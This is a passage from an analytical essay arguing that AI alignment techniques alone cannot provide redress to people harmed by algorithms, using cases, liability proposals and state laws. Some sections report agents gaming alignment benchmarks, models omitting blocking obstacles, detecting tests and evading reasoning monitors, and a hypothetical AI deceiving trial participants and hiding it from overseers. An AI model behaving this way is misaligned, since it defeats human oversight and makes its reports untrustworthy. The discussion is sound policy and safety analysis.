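Institutional remedies can fail even after someone wins. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million. Pi and colleagues report that the company has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside European jurisdiction. In March 2025, a court held Idaho's health department in contempt for delays in replacing its Medicaid formula, almost eight years after a settlement required the change. San Francisco banned facial recognition by city agencies in 2019, but voters weakened the oversight rules in 2024.

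Overseers also depend on what operators tell them. Australian officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. In 2023 the self-driving car company Cruise did not mention in its first reports to California regulators that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian 20 feet. The regulators suspended its permit after they found out.

Appeals help only the people who use them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that a right to human review puts the burden on people a decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to use it. The paper gives no figures, but on YouTube, creators appealed only about 3% of removals in 2020, though some of the other removals were surely justified. Redress schemes that require people to come forward have the same weakness. The number of people who registered for the second Robodebt settlement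 was only about a quarter of the number who had received unlawful debts, though some of those who didn't register may not have qualified.

Green focuses mainly on what reviewers do once they have a case. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by software, some emphasise the official's discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human involvement. He concludes that the research supports none of these approaches. People often defer to software even when they have evidence that it is wrong, and explanations can make them trust wrong advice more. London police officers who checked matches from a facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

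More recent work supports part of this. In an experiment described in EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were just as likely to follow advice from an AI system that discriminated as from one programmed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias, so here the technical fix helped more than the human check. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

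But people don't always defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites several studies in which judges often overrode algorithms. Green had argued that such overrides usually make decisions worse, for example by detaining more defendants and treating Black defendants more harshly. In a newer study included in the review, however, some judges outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using information it did not have. Green himself mentions that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their software's errors.

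This evidence is mostly about officials who see a recommendation before they decide. An appeal can work differently, because the person affected may bring new information. Robodebt staff, for example, cut some complainants' debts sharply after seeing their payslips. A reviewer who sees only the software's score and the same file is much less likely to find a mistake.

Green argues for replacing a weak institutional safeguard with a stronger one, rather than relying on better software alone. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that officials must constantly override. He also wants agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. This process would take time, and the Robodebt officials who kept legal advice from the Ombudsman might have written a misleading justification too.

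Even a working appeals process may not make people more comfortable with AI. In their British experiment, Dong and colleagues told some participants that rejected claimants could seek redress. Those participants believed this, but being told had no statistically significant effect on their willingness to let AI decide welfare claims. The Max Planck Society's press release about the study, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), reports a slight increase in trust, which the paper's test does not support.

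The result is limited evidence about benefit recipients because it combines the answers of 739 people, only 47% of whom were claiming the benefit in question, and none had a real claim at stake in the study. Appeals also exist mainly to correct wrong decisions, and they can do that for people who still dislike the software. But governments should not expect a right of appeal to win over claimants who object to the system itself.

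### Whether failures are over-represented

A strong objection is that all of this evidence comes from cases that went badly enough to attract attention. An operator that quietly corrects an error and compensates everyone rarely appears in a newspaper or a court record. Suppose 1,000 systems develop faults. In 900 cases the operator repairs the software and compensates everyone it harmed, and in the other 100 it only repairs the software. If journalists report five of the first group and 50 of the second, 91% of the 55 reported cases will lack redress, compared with 10% of all 1,000.

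*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method of Charles Manski's for showing how much unreported incidents could change a result. The result is calculated twice, assuming first the best and then the worst about every unreported case. In the example, someone who knew only the 55 reported cases and the total of 1,000 could conclude that between 5% and 99.5% lacked redress, a range too wide to be of much use.

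The larger studies have this problem too. Pi and colleagues searched for words like "lawsuit", so their sample favours people who fought back. Johnson and colleagues chose cases partly because enough documents existed to reconstruct them. Operators had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in this sample, but that doesn't mean campaigns succeed 60% of the time. The two studies also share cases, so they don't independently confirm each other.

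Public records miss harms as well as successes, and nobody knows which omission is larger. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children, warns that such records favour sudden, legally visible events. They are likely to undercount slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot, and none of the incidents includes a child's own account.

The problem affects some of the evidence in the seven cases less. Obermeyer and colleagues examined all the eligible patients at a hospital, not just those who complained, and Bommasani and colleagues analysed about 4.2 million job applications. These studies measure the harm well, but they can't show how often operators respond to such harms with a technical fix alone.

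Changes in incident counts over time are hard to interpret. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count combines how often people report harm, how many people use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for American conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and estimated two such conversations for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Only six of the 12 matching entries for 2025 concerned individuals, so almost all of the rise must have come from the other six, which included reports of safety tests and one entry based on a statement by OpenAI about its users.

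To get a fair sample, researchers would need to draw cases at random from operators' internal records of faults, including errors that staff caught before anyone was harmed, rather than from scandals. For each case, they would record how many people the system affected, what remedies those people could have used, and what they had received a few years later. They could then compare similar faults that operators handled differently.

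Airlines and pilots report near misses through a confidential system, but content moderation and medical AI have nothing as standardised. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving some AI systems to the authorities. As Mengesha and colleagues note, the Act doesn't require the authorities to combine those reports or publish them.

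## What the cases imply for relying on alignment techniques alone

Retraining a chatbot after a death is much like what Amsterdam did when it reweighted its training data. Both change the software so that it will treat the next person better. Alignment techniques are far more powerful than anything Amsterdam used, and they keep improving. The earlier cases are still relevant because many people in them lacked a ruling or a repayment, which a better model doesn't provide.

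### The argument in four steps

1. An alignment technique improves behaviour that its developers can specify and measure.
2. Harm also includes the errors that remain, the losses of people already hurt, and disputes over what behaviour is acceptable.
3. Dealing with these takes bodies that can decide who is right, compel an operator to act, and pay the people it harmed.
4. Alignment techniques alone therefore leave part of the harm without a remedy.

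Retraining the care-management algorithm removed most of its measured bias in a test, and Meta's VRS met its targets. But problems appeared in outcomes that nobody had set out to correct, such as the number of people Meta's ads reached and the mistakes Amsterdam's model made about women.

The cases include each kind of harm in the second step: YouTube had to reinstate videos on appeal, kidney patients were still behind in the queue after the formula changed, and the Participation Council objected to scoring welfare applicants at all.

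The third step is easier to dispute. The best evidence for it is the contrast between the two medical formulas, since only the kidney patients had a body that could order redress. An operator could compensate people voluntarily, but in these cases all the known compensation payments followed lawsuits. Courts and regulators often fail too, as Idaho's long delay showed, so the third step is only that such bodies are necessary.

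The conclusion is modest. It is close to true by definition, since retraining changes only future decisions, and it doesn't establish how much harm is left over or whether additional money should go to alignment research or to an appeals office. The practical question is whether alignment could make the remaining harm so small that nobody needs to plan for it.

### Whether anyone defends alignment alone

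Hardly anyone seems to argue that alignment techniques make institutions unnecessary. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, calls alignment "primarily a technical problem" but adds that it is also a policy problem. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) covers only technical means of preventing large-scale harm, but that is a choice of subject, and it argues that detection matters more than prevention. *AI is Not Normal Technology* predicts that superintelligent AI will change the world drastically and calls for governance as well as progress on alignment.

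The closest thing to a defence of relying on alignment alone comes from a debate among philosophers. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to a critic who defends the "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but humanity survives because people succeed in aligning it. That story is about how humanity might avoid extinction, so a person could believe it and still want courts to compensate a family after a chatbot harmed their son.

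People rely on alignment more often out of habit than as a matter of doctrine. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) say that people in AI widely assume safety is a property of the model but hardly ever say so. They think the assumption persists because it would be convenient if true. A company could then test a model, establish that it was safe, release it, and be liable only if the guarantee failed. The original version of California's SB 813, with its legal shield for certified models, came close to writing this idea into law.

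### Safety inside and outside the model

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model often lacks the information it would need to prevent harm. Their main example is a phishing email that only tells someone a deadline is near and asks her to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model never receives. A model that refused every such request would also refuse ordinary office work. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong elsewhere, for example in email scanners.

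They limit the claim in several ways. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to produce them. They also say that aligning models has some use, and that their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents than to misuse. Few of the harms in the seven cases came from misuse. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal teenager has plenty of context and still gives a terrible answer, and retraining may well be the right way to prevent another. The cases lead to a similar conclusion about alignment, but because of what happens to people after the model has failed.

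The 2024 essay is also slightly out of date. AI agents now read a user's files and past messages, so they often have more information about a request's purpose, although a determined attacker can still withhold the incriminating details.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting where people use it, and that blanket statements either way don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor had allowed for exceptions, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) draw a similar distinction between traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system where people will use it (such as a self-driving car on particular roads), and work on frontier AI, which typically looks at what a model can do in general.

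*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), which announces a new research organisation, calls alignment "only one part" of a broad set of defences. The three researchers expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They call resilience, roughly society's capacity to absorb shocks, the most neglected defence. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, a company that aligns its own model won't protect anyone from models that others leave unaligned.

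The opposing view is that technical alignment has to come first. A court can't fine software that has escaped a company's control, and a society that has lost control of its most powerful systems may not have working courts for long. Institutions would then depend on alignment. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives a related reason for urgency, which is that safety research has to speed up to keep pace as AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

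Whether alignment should come first depends mainly on whether AI systems will soon be able to defeat the institutions meant to govern them. The seven cases can't settle this, because none of the systems in them resisted being switched off. Amsterdam's model, for example, stopped when an alderman decided to stop it. But putting alignment first doesn't mean relying on it alone. Someone who thinks alignment is the most urgent research problem in the world can still support a right of appeal, which mostly takes lawyers and caseworkers who would not otherwise be doing alignment research.

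### What a tiny failure rate leaves over

Suppose AI systems handle a billion exchanges a day in which a bad answer could seriously hurt someone, and they fail in one in every ten million. That is 100 failures a day, or 36,500 a year. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of how often any real system fails.

Suppose also that investigating and correcting a failure takes ten hours of staff time, and that an employee works 1,800 hours a year.

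| Failure rate | Failures a day | Failures a year | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 36.5 million | About 203,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | 36,500 | About 200 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 365 | 2 |

People usually cite the example to warn that rare failures add up, which they do, but it also supports alignment research. An office of 200 people could look into every case at the middle failure rate, while no company or government could at the highest. Better alignment can make redress affordable, so funding one need not come at the expense of the other.

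Somebody still has to set up the office, but a company may have less reason to do so as its failures become rarer, because the people harmed are few, scattered and unlikely to know about one another.

Finding the failures would take more staff than the table allows for. If people complained about one exchange in 100,000, the company would receive 10,000 complaints a day, and at most 1% of them would concern one of the 100 real failures. The welfare office's base-rate problem therefore affects the remedy too. Failures probably also cluster among people in a crisis, whose risk may be much higher than average.

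### What alignment methods achieved in 2026

The best recent evidence for technical fixes comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). In the study, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten known failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each method was tested with about half an hour of training on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test data.

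The scoring made it hard to succeed on one narrow measure. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method had achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect, has closed 75% of the gap (0.3 out of 0.4). The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. Suppose a method closes 75% of the gap on two benchmarks but only 10% on a third. The ordinary average is 53%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.10, or about 38%. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero overall. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

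For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and did better than the untrained models in almost all simulated conversations. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Meta's targets for housing ads counted only impressions, and could also have benefited from a second measure.

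The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had submitted ideas. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the best AI method was chosen from roughly 150. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the benchmarks and refining the methods the agents find.

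The first step of the argument still holds under this division. The title limits the result to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those for which a test already exists. Anthropic likewise says that measuring the success of alignment research is very hard, although tools exist for counting common failures. The simulated conversations had at most five turns, whereas several of the chatbot lawsuits concern exchanges that lasted months. The agents also sometimes gamed the tests, and the researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and some built training data that imitated the benchmark.

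OpenAI's latest models show that one behaviour can improve while another gets worse. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two models scored about the same as their predecessor on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

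Such omissions affect redress as well as the quality of the work. Suppose an agent prepares files for a benefits appeal, can't open the claimant's payslips and doesn't say so. The official who hears the appeal will see a file that looks complete. Human review depends on an honest record, so the institution can't do its job here unless the agent is aligned.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These findings make good test results less reassuring, though they don't prove that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that make its own product look worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the model is very good at producing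 what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression.

### Where alignment differs from the earlier fixes

Reweighting Amsterdam's data changed one statistical relationship. Alignment aims more broadly to produce a general disposition, such as honesty, that holds in situations nobody tested. If it works, the complaint about narrow metrics is much weaker. The results of Chen and colleagues on unseen benchmarks are evidence that it can work, at least for specific failures in small models. But a disposition is not a remedy, because even if an honest model told a claimant that it had made a mistake, she would still need somebody to restore her payments.

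A company could let an aligned model hear appeals and issue refunds, and for small, clear mistakes this may be the fastest remedy available. It works less well when the developer disputes the claim. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, explains that a developer has a conflict of interest when it supplies the information about its system, judges that information and decides what should follow, and that no outside body can force a change. A developer's own appeals model would have the same weakness, even if it were scrupulously fair, because the developer could alter it or ignore its decisions.

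Some feared harms are irreversible, and for those prevention is worth far more than any later payment. A family can't get a child back, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that destroyed the legal system. This is the strongest reason to put alignment ahead of redress when the two compete. It doesn't apply to wrongful debts or unfair rejections, which are far more common and which institutions can often correct.

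A developer may also be unable to pay the people it harms, for example because it is bankrupt, and no company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

Finally, institutions can't require a fix that nobody knows how to build. A judge can order a welfare agency to stop averaging incomes because the alternative is obvious, but no one yet knows how to guarantee that a system far more capable than people will stay under control. Weil, who wants courts to play the leading role, concedes that no set of rules "would ensure safety", except a worldwide ban on models above a certain level of capability. Institutions can still forbid a release or make a risky one expensive.

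### Weil's charge for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever harmed them, to make risky AI development expensive. Weil draws on economics to argue that developers take too many risks unless the law makes them pay, because they profit from a risky system while other people bear much of the risk.

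Weil argues that current American law makes developers pay too little for the harm they cause, for two reasons. The first is that a victim usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and it is hard to identify a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Weil would replace this with strict liability, under which the developer pays however careful it was. The second reason is that the worst disasters would bankrupt the developer or leave no court to sue in. He would therefore charge developers for those disasters in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

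In one hypothetical case, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is 0.002 × $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Dividing this among the participants gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

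Under the plan, the participants would receive 200 times their losses, while the victims of the larger catastrophe would get nothing if it happened. Weil accepts this because he values liability mainly as a deterrent, to prevent catastrophes.

The punitive damages depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk, which nobody can measure well. If the jury put the risk at 0.02%, the damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk rests on some such estimate, and that a jury can at least examine how a particular system failed. This is a fair reply to supporters of regulation, who have to guess earlier and with less evidence, but it may not satisfy a judge. American courts are reluctant to allow punitive damages at a high multiple of the actual loss. In 2003 the Supreme Court wrote that few awards above a single-digit multiple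 would be constitutional, and Weil's multiple is 200. He thinks state courts or legislatures could change the rules on punitive damages, but neither can remove a constitutional limit.

The plan also depends on near misses happening. A charge of $2 billion covers the whole expected cost only if the developer is sure to face it. If one such deployment in ten led to a near miss, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million. Raising the charge to $20 billion would restore the incentive in theory, but some developers could not pay it. Weil acknowledges that his approach works badly where warnings are unlikely. In a discussion under his summary, he also conceded that companies might learn to eliminate small accidents without doing much about large ones. That would be another case of narrowing, with near misses as the measure of compliance. He would reduce the problem by linking punitive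 damages to precautions that would have lowered the risk of both small and large accidents.

Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, to deal with companies that are reckless or short of money. A developer that could not find an affordable policy, or enough capital to insure itself, could not deploy the model. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure.

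### Replies to Weil

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung gave tort law a useful but secondary role. They pointed out that victims may never learn that AI was involved, cases can take years, and damages can't deter a harm that costs more than the company is worth. They would fill these gaps with regulation. Weil, responding to them, thinks regulators know too little about frontier AI to write good rules and have no good way to make companies search for better safety methods, whereas liability gives companies a reason to search because they pay for whatever goes wrong.

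Others think Weil asks too much of developers. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he responds to Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who fears that different liability rules in each state would stifle innovation and hurt smaller companies. Weil also has exceptions of his own, including public-good problems, which he accepts liability alone can't solve (*The limits of liability*, Weil, 2024). For example, safety research that benefits every developer may need subsidies.

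The most thorough reply is Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because AI models bring large benefits to people who never pay the developer. He also shows that strict liability can fail when the damages would bankrupt the company. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it has no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, and save the company.

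Weil's punitive damages partly address this problem. The expected damage is $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one, so after a near miss the riskier choice would cost the developer $40 billion more. That difference would matter to a developer rich enough to pay. A developer that could not pay even $10 billion would be in the same situation as in Ramakrishnan's example.

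Ramakrishnan's other objection, which also applies to negligence, is that liability discourages developers from investigating how their models harm people, because the findings become evidence for the people who sue them. The distress classifiers in the chatbot cases raise the same problem. He finds this disincentive especially worrying for frontier AI, because society depends on developers to discover the risks. Legislatures could impose extra damages on companies that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but he doubts that this would be enough. In 2024 he wrote that it might be premature for regulators to impose detailed rules. He now thinks dangerous capabilities are emerging, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks under independent supervision before anyone is hurt.

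For people already hurt, his most useful proposal is a smaller one. If a model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, the family should be able to take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. They would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death. This would save families some of the cost of finding experts, many of whom have worked for AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

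### What three state laws add

Three American states have begun to require some of the supervision that Ramakrishnan wants. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

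These laws give officials information that developers might otherwise withhold. Mandatory reports also weaken the incentive not to look for harm, though companies can still avoid reporting harms by choosing not to look for them. The Illinois audits could help uncover those harms. Their effect will depend on what happens after a bad result, since New York City's hiring law also requires independent audits but lets employers ignore the results.

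In California and New York, the state's attorney general enforces these duties through fines, which do not compensate anyone who has been hurt. California's separate law on companion chatbots, by contrast, lets injured people sue. The California law that imposes these duties is also aimed at catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A wrongful debt or one teenager's death would fall far below that threshold.

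The laws may still help some injured people indirectly. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that when a company breaks a statute meant to prevent a certain kind of harm, courts often treat this as strong evidence of negligence towards the victims of that harm. A plaintiff could also use a developer's published framework in court to compare what the developer promised with what it did. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that even voluntary AI safety standards already carry legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable and not merely by what is common. But a plaintiff would still have to find a lawyer and prove that the failure caused her injury. Evidence that a developer broke the statute would probably help least with the everyday harms that SB 53 wasn't written to prevent.
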